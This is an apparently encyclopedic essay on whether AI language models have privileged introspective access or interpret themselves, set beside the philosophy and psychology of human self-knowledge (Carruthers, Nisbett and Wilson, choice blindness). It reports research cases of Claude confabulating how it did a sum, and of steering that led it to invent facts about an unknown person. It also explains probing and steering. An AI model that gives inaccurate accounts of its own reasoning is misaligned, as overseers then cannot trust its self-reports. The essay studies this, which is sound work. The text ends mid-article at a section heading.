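# Privileged introspective access and self-interpretation in artificial minds

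## What would it mean for an AI to know its own mind directly?

In the philosophy of mind, privileged access is a way of knowing a mind's states that its owner has and an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with hunger. A hungry person knows it without consulting outward evidence, while everyone else has to go by the person's face, words or physiological measurements. Philosophers have long argued about whether people really have such access, and to which of their states. Since about 2024, AI researchers have been asking the same about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs readily produce self-reports, which are statements about their own states, dispositions or workings. For example, a chatbot may output that it is unsure of a date or that it picked an answer for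 a particular reason.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes an unusually clear case of a model's explanation differing from its actual computation. Claude correctly answered 95 to the sum 36 + 59. When asked how it got there, Claude describes the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. But when researchers traced the computation inside the network, they found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum roughly and the other working out the last digit exactly, which the network then combined.

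A model could come to say "I carried the 1" in two ways. On the privileged-access hypothesis, some internal route leads from a state or process to the words about it, and nobody who has only the conversation can use that route. On the self-interpretation hypothesis, the model works out what to say about itself as an observer would, from evidence such as its words, behaviour and situation. Self-interpretation looks like the better explanation for the sum, because anyone who learned addition at school and saw the question and answer would guess that whoever did the sum carried the 1. Anthropic similarly suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, while it had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide. The result was a confabulation, a sincere-sounding account of one's own reasons that does not come from the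 real cause.

A model that makes up some of its self-reports might still introspect on other occasions, as Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, finds the evidence mixed. It concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

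If models have privileged access, asking them could replace some of the work of outside evaluators. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) have this benefit in mind in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. If models lack such access, an AI that vouches for its own honesty or good intentions adds nothing to what a careful reader of its transcripts could conclude.

### Three claims under one name

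Talk of privileged access often runs together three claims about self-knowledge, and an experiment can bear on one of them without touching the others.

In Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), the philosopher Alex Byrne writes that people's beliefs about their own mental states are generally more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about the mental states of others. Byrne calls this advantage in reliability "privileged access". He uses "peculiar access" for a claim about method, that people have a way of finding out about their own minds that works only in their own case. Byrne's *Introspection and Evidence* gives the example of an itch. However Anna finds out that she itches, she cannot find out about Ben's itch in that way. She has to watch him scratch, spot the insect bite or take his word for it.

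A mind could know itself more reliably than others know it without having a special method for doing so. Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that people know themselves at most somewhat better than they know others, because they are always present to observe their own behaviour. A mind could also have a private channel to its own states that is so noisy that a good observer would be more accurate.

A much stronger claim is that self-knowledge cannot go wrong. It has two parts, infallibility (whoever judges that they are in a mental state is in it) and omniscience (whoever is in a mental state knows that they are). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), few if any contemporary philosophers accept either one for all mental states. In the entry's counterexample, Kate's therapist convinces her that she distrusts her mother, when in fact she trusts her. Her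 belief about her own attitude is false, which contradicts infallibility, and she doesn't know that she trusts her mother, which contradicts omniscience.

The AI debate is rarely about infallibility. Song and colleagues state that introspection in their sense need not be perfectly reliable, so Claude's mistake about carrying the 1 counts only against infallibility, which they do not claim. Researchers mostly disagree about Byrne's peculiar access, though they tend to call it "privileged access", a phrase Byrne uses in a different sense. They treat reliability as a sign of this access. As Barez and colleagues state the hypothesis, a model can access internal variables that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour, and this gives it an advantage in interpreting itself.

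Whether a model knows its own mind better than an outsider does is easier to measure than whether it has a direct channel to it. But the presence or absence of such an advantage is imperfect evidence about the channel. The model might do better only because it has more of the ordinary evidence, as Ryle thought people do about themselves. A channel might also be too weak to produce an advantage that an experiment could detect.

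### How a language model produces a sentence about itself

What could a private channel even be in a language model? It helps to follow the sum through the machine.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that "36 + 59 =" makes four of them. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. A transformer, the network design behind most current chatbots, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write what happens at layer ℓ as

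h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Attn stands for attention, the component that moves information between positions. MLP is a small network that transforms the information at a single position, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has made its addition. Because each layer only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have written.

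In the example, the "=" position starts out with no information about 36 or 59, so attention has to bring information about both numbers there. The rough estimate and the exact last digit are then patterns in the network's activations (also called hidden states), the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the computation has worked, "95" gets most of the probability. A single run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. A sampling routine then picks a token, often the most likely one, and appends it to the text. The model runs again to produce the next token, so it receives its own output as input, in the same form as the user's words.

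However, while the model is producing its explanation, attention can draw on the activations at earlier positions as well as the text, including those at the "=" where the network worked out the sum. The architecture therefore leaves room for a private route here, but whether training ever builds one is an empirical question.

Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does and that stay fixed while the model answers. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller, round of training that adjusts the weights, and it can teach a model to describe itself in a particular way. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without having inspected anything. A developer could likewise fine-tune Claude to answer questions about how it adds with "I combined a rough estimate with an exact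 last digit". That answer would be true, but Claude would still be reciting what it was trained to say. Similarly, if Claude had really added by carrying, "I carried the 1" would have been correct but might still have come from schoolbook explanations. Accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish privileged access from other explanations of a self-report.

Researchers can also read activations from outside, or change them. For reading they often use a probe, a small classifier trained to pick out a property from a network's activations. To build one for the sum, one would record the vector h at the "=" position for thousands of additions, label each by whether its answer ends in 5, and fit a vector w and a constant b so that

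p = σ(w·h + b)

gives the probability of a final 5. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Probes make mistakes. The ones that Aoki and colleagues trained to recognise positive sentiment, moral acceptability and truth had an average test accuracy of 73.1%. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may never use it.

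Researchers often change activations by adding a vector, a method called steering. For example, one could average the activations over sums that end in 5 and subtract the average over sums that end in 7. Models often seem to store a concept as a direction in the space of activations. If Claude stores the last digit that way, the difference, v, roughly represents "5 rather than 7", and replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, should push the model towards an answer that ends in 5. Steering is useful for studying self-reports because it changes the internal state without changing the text, so an outsider who has only the text cannot detect the change.

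### Why "it used its internal states" settles nothing

A language model computes everything it produces from its internal states, so the fact that Claude computed its explanation of the sum this way doesn't show that it introspected. Claude also computed the answer "95" from its internal states, and would have done the same to translate the question into French. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this point with sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. A model that labels a film review as positive is reading out its hidden states, but nobody takes this to show that the model is introspecting on its representation of sentiment.

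To judge whether an AI knows its own mind directly, we need to know which internal states its report depends on, and how. Claude's explanation of the sum should have some link to the two paths that produced the 95. If Claude's account of its method stayed the same however a researcher disrupted the path that makes the rough estimate, the account would not come from that path. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a similar criterion, that a decision and the report about it should share computational structure.

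Reports of ignorance are a harder case, because some of them do depend on an internal state related to what the model knows. Anthropic's researchers found a circuit in Claude that is active by default and leads the model to state that it lacks the information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for "known entities", which suppress this circuit, and Claude answers. A question about Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise, leaves the circuit active, and Claude declines. The researchers changed this report by artificially activating the "known answer" features, which led Claude to state quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

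These refusals have a stronger claim to privileged access than "I carried the 1" did, but an observer who knows roughly which people are famous could predict most of them from the question alone. The state behind them also seems cruder than the report suggests. Anthropic found that the circuit can misfire when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Familiarity then switches off the default refusal, and the model makes up an answer. In those cases the signal tracks whether the name is familiar, while a report of knowledge or ignorance should track whether the model has the answer. Singh and colleagues consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient for introspection in a strong sense, which they say also requires an internal state that represents something about another of the model's states.

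The text that a model has already produced makes the self-interpretation hypothesis stronger still. When a user asks Claude how it did the sum, its input includes both the question and the "95", and a human reader can see them too. Lindsey describes a model that a researcher has steered to obsess about some concept. The model recognises its obsession after a few sentences, by which time any reader could have noticed it. Song and colleagues compare this sort of inference to that of a person whose temperature an experimenter takes during sleep. On waking, the person looks at the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The report is about the person's own body, and the fever caused it by way of the thermometer, but anyone else in the room could have read the same number.

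Self-interpretation of this kind can be useful, and it could be right most of the time. But evidence for privileged access has to come from reports containing information that the visible text and general knowledge don't already supply. In 2025, a model's unprompted report that it added two numbers by combining a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit would have been a fair candidate, provided nobody had trained it to give that account. The same report would be weaker evidence today, because Anthropic's description of the two paths has been public since March 2025 and a newer model could have learned it from its training data.

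## Do people know their own thoughts by interpreting themselves?

Philosophers developed the self-interpretation hypothesis for people long before anyone could ask a chatbot about its reasoning. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle wrote that people can find out the same sorts of things about themselves as about others, and that "the methods of finding them out are much the same".

Self-interpretation is a plausible account of how people know their character traits. To learn whether she is vain, a woman has to think back over how she has behaved, and her friends would use similar evidence. The account seems absurd for passing thoughts, because she doesn't have to watch herself to know that she is thinking about the weather. Ryle's answer, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that we learn what other people think by hearing them talk, and we are also aware of our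 own silent talk, or inner speech. If the woman silently remarks that it will rain, she has the same sort of evidence about her thoughts as a friend would have if she had said it aloud.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has built this idea into a psychological theory called interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory. It is the most developed argument that people have no direct access to their own beliefs and decisions.

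### One faculty for every mind

*How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) compares four accounts of how self-knowledge relates to mindreading, the ability to attribute thoughts and wishes to minds based on evidence. The accounts differ over propositional attitudes, states such as believing that something is so, or wanting or intending it to be so.

- People have two separate mechanisms, one for reading other minds and one for monitoring their own. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend this account.
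- People have a single mechanism with two kinds of input. It interprets other people's behaviour, but it also receives its owner's attitudes directly.
- Self-knowledge comes first. People recognise their own attitudes directly, and they understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Alvin Goldman holds a view of this kind.
- Mindreading comes first. People have one faculty for attributing attitudes, and they learn about their own by turning it on themselves.

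Carruthers defends the last account, the only one that doesn't assume direct knowledge of one's own attitudes. On this account, the interpretation is fast and unconscious. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a definition on which a process is interpretive if it uses information about a person's circumstances, their current or recent behaviour, or other parts of their recent mental life. We have to rely on the same sort of information to understand other people.

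The "sensory access" in the theory's name refers to what the mindreading faculty receives. Attention selects some of the output of a person's senses, and the brain then broadcasts it to many systems at once, including the mindreading faculty. Mental images and inner speech are broadcast in the same way, but according to the theory, beliefs and decisions are not.

Suppose Maria is packing for a trip and silently says to herself, "I'll take the umbrella." Her brain broadcasts the sentence, and her mindreading faculty receives it along with the sight of a grey sky and a half-packed bag. The faculty infers that she has decided to take the umbrella. But she might have said the same sentence while predicting what she would do, or while rehearsing an answer for her husband. If she did decide, the faculty had to work that out from the broadcast evidence.

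Carruthers exempts a large part of the mind from this. As the review describes his position, people know without interpretation what they are seeing, hearing or imagining, and they know some of their feelings the same way, such as currently wanting or liking something. His reason is that the mindreading faculty needs perceptual input to interpret anyone. For example, it needs a representation of a smile to work out why someone is smiling. Given that input and the concept of seeing, it can also conclude "I am seeing a person smiling".

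In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of...*, Carruthers accepts the theory's startling consequences that there are hardly any kinds of conscious propositional attitude and that there is no conscious agency. In the example, the sentence about the umbrella is conscious, but the decision behind it is not.

Carruthers proposes that people seem to know their own thoughts directly, even though they are interpreting themselves, because the mindreading faculty contains two built-in rules. One leads from "she thinks she is in mental state M" to "she is in M", and the other from "she thinks she is not in M" to "she is not in M". These rules are useful for understanding other people, who are usually right about their own attitudes. When people apply the rules to themselves, the rules imply that they can't be mistaken. The rules also cut interpretation short. People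 sometimes stop to wonder what someone else meant by an ambiguous remark, but the faculty settles on its first reading of their own inner speech, so they have no doubts and never notice that they are interpreting.

This explanation may be too narrow. The reviewer points out that the two rules would explain why people are drawn to the idea that they cannot be wrong about their own minds. But few contemporary philosophers believe that, and a person could reject it and still think that some self-knowledge is direct. So even if Carruthers is right about the rules, some self-knowledge could still be direct, and the case against that has to come from experiments.

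### How people get their own minds wrong

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported the best-known experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop, asked 52 passers-by which was the best, and then asked why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

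In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of products. Pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to name the detergent Tide. On average, such pairs doubled the rate of target answers from 10% to 20%. The students rarely mentioned the words when explaining their answers, and tended to say things like "Tide is the best-known detergent".

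Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such experiments were applying common beliefs about why people do things. If so, outsiders should give the same explanations, and Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows in 1977. Participants read a job applicant's file and judged the applicant on several qualities. The experimenters varied details such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview. Participants then reported how much each detail had influenced their judgments. A separate group, which had not seen the file, estimated how such details would influence someone. The two groups gave nearly the same answers, and both were mostly wrong. Participants did know what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but the outsiders guessed that correctly too.

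Split-brain patients provide more dramatic cases. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues could show something to the right hemisphere alone, while the left hemisphere did the talking. They showed one patient's right hemisphere a snowy scene and his left hemisphere a chicken's claw, and asked him to pick related pictures. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked a shovel. When they asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In another case, they flashed the word "walk" to the right hemisphere. The patient got up, and when they asked where he was going, he said to get a Coke.

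People with intact brains also defend choices they did not make. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials. Counting everyone who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

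Hall and Johansson called this choice blindness and later found it in other settings. In 2010 they swapped the jams and teas that supermarket shoppers had chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. In 2012 they used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many then argued for the opposite of their original answers.

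Carruthers gives most space to experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Students who oppose higher tuition fees, for example, might have to argue for them. The experimenters lead one group to believe that they have little choice, and the other that they have chosen freely, for example by having them sign a form that says so. Both groups usually argue equally well, but afterwards only those who think they chose freely report weaker opposition to the fees, or even support for them.

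The students are not simply persuaded by their own essays, since that should happen in both groups. Carruthers thinks that those who wrote freely see themselves as having chosen to do something bad, and feel bad about it. When they get the questionnaire, they try out possible answers and give the one that feels right. That answer makes their behaviour look less bad, and the discomfort goes away. If the first question is about how much tuition fees matter, students will play down the issue, even if they rated it very important a few weeks earlier. They then report the same opposition to higher fees as before.

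### From "sometimes" to "always"

The argument from confabulation can be set out in steps.

1. People sometimes sincerely attribute thoughts to themselves that they did not have.
2. Their mistakes resemble those that an observer would make, so in these cases they are probably interpreting themselves.
3. They do not notice that they are doing so. The impression of knowing a thought directly is therefore no proof of direct access.
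4. Some of the mistakes concern ordinary current thoughts in situations where people should have been paying attention. If people had direct access to any of their attitudes, they should have it here.
5. Nobody has found a principled way to say when people use direct access and when they interpret that would fit all the data.
6. The best explanation is that they always interpret.

The experiments support steps 1 to 3 well. Defenders of direct access such as Nichols, Stich and Goldman can accept all three steps by becoming what Carruthers calls dual-method theorists, who think people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes know their thoughts directly. The dispute is over steps 4 and 5, and much of the evidence has little bearing on them.

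The shoppers knew which pair of stockings they had chosen but were wrong about why. Direct access to one's thoughts need not reveal what caused them. In the split-brain patients, surgery had cut the route by which the speaking hemisphere could have learned what the other had seen, so a believer in direct access would also expect these patients to make mistakes. The people who defended the wrong photograph may have known their preference while they had it, but they were describing a choice made a few seconds earlier, with misleading evidence in their hands.

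The essay-writing results are harder for dual-method theorists to explain away, because the students are asked what they believe at that moment, which should bring the belief to mind. If the students were directly aware of opposing the fees, they would know that they were lying on the questionnaire, and Carruthers argues that this should make them feel worse. He thinks it unlikely that they really change their minds and that their reports are therefore true, because their beliefs do not change unless they get a chance to express them. He also sees no plausible way for a question alone to produce a new belief.

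That last step seems open to challenge, because people may form some opinions only when asked for them. A student asked about tuition fees might form a view from whatever seems relevant at the time, including the essay and the discomfort it caused. The student could then be accurately reporting a new and badly founded opinion. If so, the experiment would show that attitudes are easily influenced, but would not settle how people know about them.

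Other critics have tried to explain why people give made-up reasons without denying that they have direct access to their own thoughts. *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* (Rimkevičius, 2020) reviews several of these explanations. Georges Rey suggests that participants make up reasons because of conversational pressure, though experimenters usually go to great lengths to minimise it. Sophie Keeling proposes that people do so because they want to meet an obligation to explain their attitudes knowledgeably. Rimkevičius replies that people also make mistakes about mere causes of their behaviour, where no such obligation applies. A desire to meet this obligation could also influence how people interpret themselves, which would fit Carruthers's theory.

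Rimkevičius is more critical of the evidence on decisions. Carruthers relied heavily on two studies, from 1992 and 1999, whose methods may be too weak to support his conclusions. Better studies have since found that people sometimes deny having made a decision they did make. There is less evidence that people report a decision when they made none. The closest evidence comes from choice-blindness experiments, in which people accept a decision as theirs after making a different one.

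Psychologists also design these experiments to produce errors, so the results are weak evidence of how often people are wrong in daily life. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that does not depend on tricks. Participants choose between options, such as homes or films, that differ in several respects, and then report how they think they chose. The researchers use a computational model to infer the actual process from the pattern of choices, and score each person's report against it. This measures accuracy in fairly ordinary choices. But a high score would not refute the ISA theory, because Carruthers accepts that people's reports of their attitudes are generally reliable and denies only that a special kind of access makes them so.

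Errors can still reveal how a system works when it gets things right. Psychologists use visual illusions to study ordinary vision, and do not suppose that illusions involve a separate visual system. Carruthers can similarly argue that a single faculty, usually right but sometimes wrong, explains self-knowledge more simply than two methods do. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A dual-method theorist might still supply the principle missing from step 5, for instance that people know directly what they are judging at this moment and interpret only when asked about causes, past choices or long-standing opinions. The essay-writing results count against this proposal only if Carruthers is right that the students' beliefs had not changed.

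It is also unclear how self-interpretation could yield knowledge. One of the philosophers commenting on Carruthers's essay asks what entitles a person to move from "I silently said that fees should not rise" to "I believe that fees should not rise". Knowing that one's inner speech usually matches one's beliefs would help, but checking this would require another way of knowing those beliefs. Perhaps the person doesn't need to check. If the mindreading faculty is in fact reliable, that may be enough for knowledge, just as a child can learn what her mother wants from what her mother says without first checking that the two match.

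### Can one ability fail without the other?

Nichols and Stich argued that knowledge of one's own mind and knowledge of other minds can be impaired separately, which should not happen if a single faculty attributes attitudes to everyone. Autistic people often have trouble with mindreading, but Nichols and Stich thought that they know their own minds normally. People with schizophrenia who have "passivity symptoms", such as the experience that someone else is controlling their movements, seemed to have the opposite problem, with poor self-knowledge and intact mindreading.

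Carruthers replied that it is highly controversial whether one ability is impaired without the other in autism or in schizophrenia generally. He traces passivity symptoms to a fault in the mechanism that compares expected and actual feedback from a movement. An intact mindreading faculty would then produce a natural interpretation of a faulty signal. Robbins (2009), in *Guilt by dissociation*, considered it premature to conclude from the clinical and developmental evidence that neither ability ever occurs without the other.

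Carruthers and his colleagues later tested the prediction about autism themselves. Rimkevičius reports that they found autistic people were worse than others at detecting lies. In a further study, they compared mindreading with performance on two kinds of task about uncertainty. Explicit tasks require people to judge how sure they are, while implicit tasks only require that uncertainty affect what they do. People who did worse at mindreading also did worse on the explicit tasks, whether or not they were autistic. Mindreading was not linked to performance on the implicit tasks, and autistic participants did as well on those as other participants.

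This is what the ISA theory predicts, though two abilities can be correlated without being the same ability, for example if both depend on verbal skill. The contrast between the tasks is also useful because a creature can act on its uncertainty without representing that it is uncertain. The default refusal circuit that Anthropic found in Claude might work this way, stopping the model from answering without representing anything about the model's own knowledge.

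One patient remains difficult to explain. Both of the patient's hands made inappropriate movements, but the patient denied intending those of the left hand and claimed to have intended those of the right. Uwe Peters argues that neither a healthy nor a damaged mindreading faculty would produce this combination. Rimkevičius concedes the difficulty but doubts that rival theories do better, because damage to an introspective mechanism should also affect the patient's reports about both hands.

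Evidence from children and apes is mixed. In tests that use language, children start to understand their own false beliefs at about the same age as other people's, around four, as the ISA theory predicts. However, great apes have passed some tests of understanding others' false beliefs, and there is no evidence that they attribute false beliefs to themselves. Rimkevičius calls this perhaps the most significant new challenge to the theory. A defender could reply that a species might evolve mindreading first and apply it to itself only later.

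### Thoughts without words or images

It would count strongly against the ISA theory if people could be aware of a thought with no sensory trace of it. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has collected reports that seem to describe this. His participants carry a beeper that goes off at unpredictable times and describe what they were experiencing just before each beep. Some report "unsymbolised thinking", a definite thought with no words, images or other symbols.

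According to Rimkevičius, Carruthers answers that the participants probably had sensory cues but missed or forgot them. Such cues can be brief and fragmentary, they may occur just before or after the moment in question, and the beep may interfere with memory of them. The reports also vary a great deal. Some people never mention unsymbolised thinking, and others take back what they said about it.

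If, as this reply holds, a participant who reports no cue must have overlooked one, it is hard to see what report could count against the theory. A better test would compare situations with different amounts of sensory evidence. Rey suggests studying something like meditation, where people have few outward clues to their own state of mind and would need non-sensory awareness to know it. But when Hurlburt and colleagues sampled the experience of people resting in a brain scanner, they found no fewer sensory cues than usual. A meditation expert whom Hurlburt studied earlier reported experiences that were more sensory than other people's. Both studies were very small.

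In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked and when. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a puzzle is saying what they are attending to at that moment, and such reports can be a good guide to how they solve it. Nisbett and Wilson, by contrast, often asked people about causes they had never attended to, so people had little choice but to guess.

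Carruthers can accept most of this, because expressing a thought differs from attributing it to oneself. A person who says "the small disc goes on the left" while working on a puzzle is talking about the disc. If she says "I have decided to put the small disc on the left", she is talking about her own mind, and on the ISA theory she can reach that conclusion by hearing and interpreting her first remark. Thinking aloud can therefore be an excellent record of thought without involving introspection. Ericsson and Simon's point does limit what follows from Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, which provide little evidence about how well people can report their thoughts while they are having them.

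### Why should seeing be exempt?

Some philosophers go further than Carruthers and hold that all reports of one's own mental states are interpretive. They follow Wilfrid Sellars, who compared our talk of inner thoughts to a theory that explains behaviour. To say "I see something red", a person has to apply the concept of seeing, which belongs to the same everyday psychology as the concept of belief. On this view, there is no principled reason to treat reports of belief as interpretive but not reports of seeing.

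Carruthers draws this line because the mindreading faculty receives perceptions as input. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds an ambiguity in what it means to have access to a perception. It could mean having the information that *I see a red tomato*, or only the information that *there is a red tomato there*. The faculty needs only the information about the tomato to interpret other people. Someone can know that a red tomato is there without seeing it, for example by feeling a ripe tomato in the dark. Carruthers's partial answer is that vision and touch present different content, so the faculty might be able to tell from the content that it comes from sight. The reviewer finds his remarks on this insightful but thinks he underrates the problem.

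Ori Friedman and Adam Petrashek raise an objection from the opposite direction, which has a similar ambiguity. They argue that mindreading often relies on one's own beliefs. For example, I might infer that Louise, an expert on British history, knows that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, because I believe that it did. If my mindreading faculty can use this belief, they ask, why can't it attribute the belief to me? The reviewer answers that the faculty may have access to *what* I believe, that the battle was in 1066, without access to the fact *that* I believe it.

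This reply blocks the quick argument for direct access to beliefs, but it equally undermines the quick argument for direct access to perceptions. If getting from "there is a tomato" to "I see a tomato" counts as direct, Carruthers needs to explain why getting from "the battle was in 1066" to "I believe that the battle was in 1066" does not. Defenders of transparency accounts, which hold that people learn what they believe by considering the world, think the step to belief is direct too. Carruthers objects that the faculty would first need to be informed that a judgment was taking place, which would amount to the inner sense he rejects. The reviewer is not convinced, because ordinary reasoning moves from one belief to another without one. The theory's exemption for sensory states therefore looks like its least secure part.

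### More evidence without another channel

If the ISA theory is right, Maria can still know her own mind better than her sister does. She hears her inner speech, sees her mental images and remembers more of what she has done. To know her beliefs and decisions, she interprets this extra evidence with the same faculty her sister uses to interpret her. In Byrne's terms, she could have privileged access to these attitudes, meaning that she is more reliable about them, even though she knows them by interpreting herself.

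Carruthers notes, however, that more data does not always lead to more reliable conclusions, and Ryle thought that some things are easier to find out about other people than about oneself. The students who wrote against their own opinions had more information about themselves than anyone else did, but they also had a motive to misread it.

The same reasoning applies to a language model. A model that interprets itself could outdo an observer because its context contains a hidden instruction or some of its own reasoning that the observer's context lacks. If the observer gets the same text and is equally good at interpreting it, that advantage should disappear. If the observer is a weaker model, some advantage may remain simply because the observer is worse at interpretation.

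A self-interpreter also needs some input that it can use without first interpreting itself. In people, according to Carruthers, this input is whatever the brain broadcasts. A language model has at least the text in its context, and perhaps also the internal states that are ready to be put into words, which Anthropic researchers identified in 2026. A model could have private access to these states and still have no direct access to whatever plays the role of beliefs and intentions in it.

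Carruthers's case against direct access to one's own attitudes depends on facts about human beings, such as the mistakes they make and the way their abilities develop. It gives no reason to think that training could not build such access into a neural network. However, it is a reason to discount chatbots' descriptions of their self-knowledge as evidence of direct access. Chatbots learn to talk about minds from text by people who mostly assume they know their own thoughts directly, so a chatbot would probably describe its self-knowledge the same way whether or not it had direct access.

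## What direct routes to self-knowledge have philosophers proposed?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Do you believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" and it answers yes. If Carruthers's theory were true of the chatbot, the chatbot would have reached this answer by interpreting itself, perhaps from what it had said about Australia earlier in the conversation. Many philosophers think that people, at least, can answer such questions more directly. Some posit an inner sense, a mechanism that detects a person's own mental states. Others defend transparency, the view that people find out what they believe by thinking about the world. Constitutive theorists hold that having a belief and knowing that one has it are not two separate things, so no mechanism is needed to connect them.

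All this assumes that a chatbot has beliefs to know about. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the easiest argument that it does. Language models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something believes it. A sceptic can reply that a model only carries information, as an atlas does. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose a stricter test, which *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises. A model's supposed beliefs should meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and one verbal report is not enough. Suppose that the chatbot in the Canberra example meets these conditions, with an internal state that represents Canberra as the capital and that the chatbot relies on to answer quizzes and plan trips.

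### A detector for one's own beliefs

John Locke thought that people had an "internal sense", much like the outer senses except that it had nothing to do with external objects. In the twentieth century David Armstrong described it as a self-scanning process that takes mental states as input and produces representations of them, an idea William Lycan later elaborated. The scanner works by cause and effect, so its owner needs no evidence and no idea of how it works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong accepted the odd consequence that someone's scanner could in principle connect to another person's mind, and she would then know his thoughts as directly as her own. On this account, people have private access to their own minds only because of how they happen to be wired.

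Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, propose a particularly simple mechanism. They describe the mind as having a "Belief Box" and a "Desire Box". A representation is in the Belief Box if it has the causes and effects typical of beliefs; the boxes are not places in the brain. A Monitoring Mechanism produces self-knowledge by copying a representation p from the Belief Box, embedding the copy in "I believe that ___", and putting the result in the Belief Box. It does the same for representations in the Desire Box, using "I desire that ___". The mechanism needs no theory of how minds work, and Nichols and Stich think it would be trivial to implement.

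They argue for it by elimination. People can say what they are thinking while sitting still, so they can't be relying on their behaviour. If they use the mindreading faculty to work out their own thoughts, it must have some further input, most obviously the thoughts themselves. But a faculty that already received the contents of the Belief Box would not need to infer them.

A longer version of the paper supports this with an experiment on silent thinking. Participants judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order, and afterwards reported that they had silently recited a stretch of the alphabet. Nichols and Stich point out that reaction times correlated with the number of letters participants remembered reciting, which suggests that the reports were accurate. However, Carruthers can explain this, because he thinks the mindreading faculty receives inner speech. The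 experiment is evidence against the much less plausible view that we know ourselves only from outward behaviour.

Nichols and Stich have a better answer to the evidence on confabulation. They separate detecting a mental state from reasoning about it, for example to explain what it caused. On their account, the monitor only detects. People reason about their own minds with the same theory they use for other people's, and they make the same mistakes. In one study, participants took a placebo after hearing that it would give them palpitations and butterflies in the stomach. They then tolerated stronger electric shocks, but most denied that the information about the pill had made any difference. This mistake about a cause doesn't show that they were wrong about any thought they were having. The distinction between detecting and reasoning would supply the principle that Carruthers says dual-method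 theorists lack, though the essay-writing results remain a difficulty for it.

An older worry about inner sense starts from the idea that beliefs are partly defined by what they do. Believing that there is lemonade in the fridge involves being disposed to go there when one wants some, and to be surprised if one finds none. Paul Boghossian argued that nobody could discover such relations by inspecting an inner state, much as one can't tell which door a key opens by looking at it. Some philosophers reply that people can recognise a state without identifying the relations that make it the state it is. The Monitoring Mechanism could work this way, because it copies from the Belief Box and so doesn't have to check whether what it finds there is a belief.

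A neural network has no labelled box for beliefs, though. The same representation might be active when a chatbot asserts that Canberra is the capital, supposes it for the sake of argument, or writes dialogue for a character who says it. An artificial monitor would have to detect whatever distinguishes belief from these other cases, then produce a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about the first representation. Singh and colleagues compare this to reflection in programming, which lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as use the values themselves.

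Accurate reports alone would not show that a model had such a monitor. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring the state as such. Selective damage would be more convincing evidence. Researchers would probably have found a monitor if disabling one component left the chatbot able to name Canberra in a quiz and work out what other people believed, but unable to say whether it believed that Canberra was Australia's capital.

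### Answering by looking at the world

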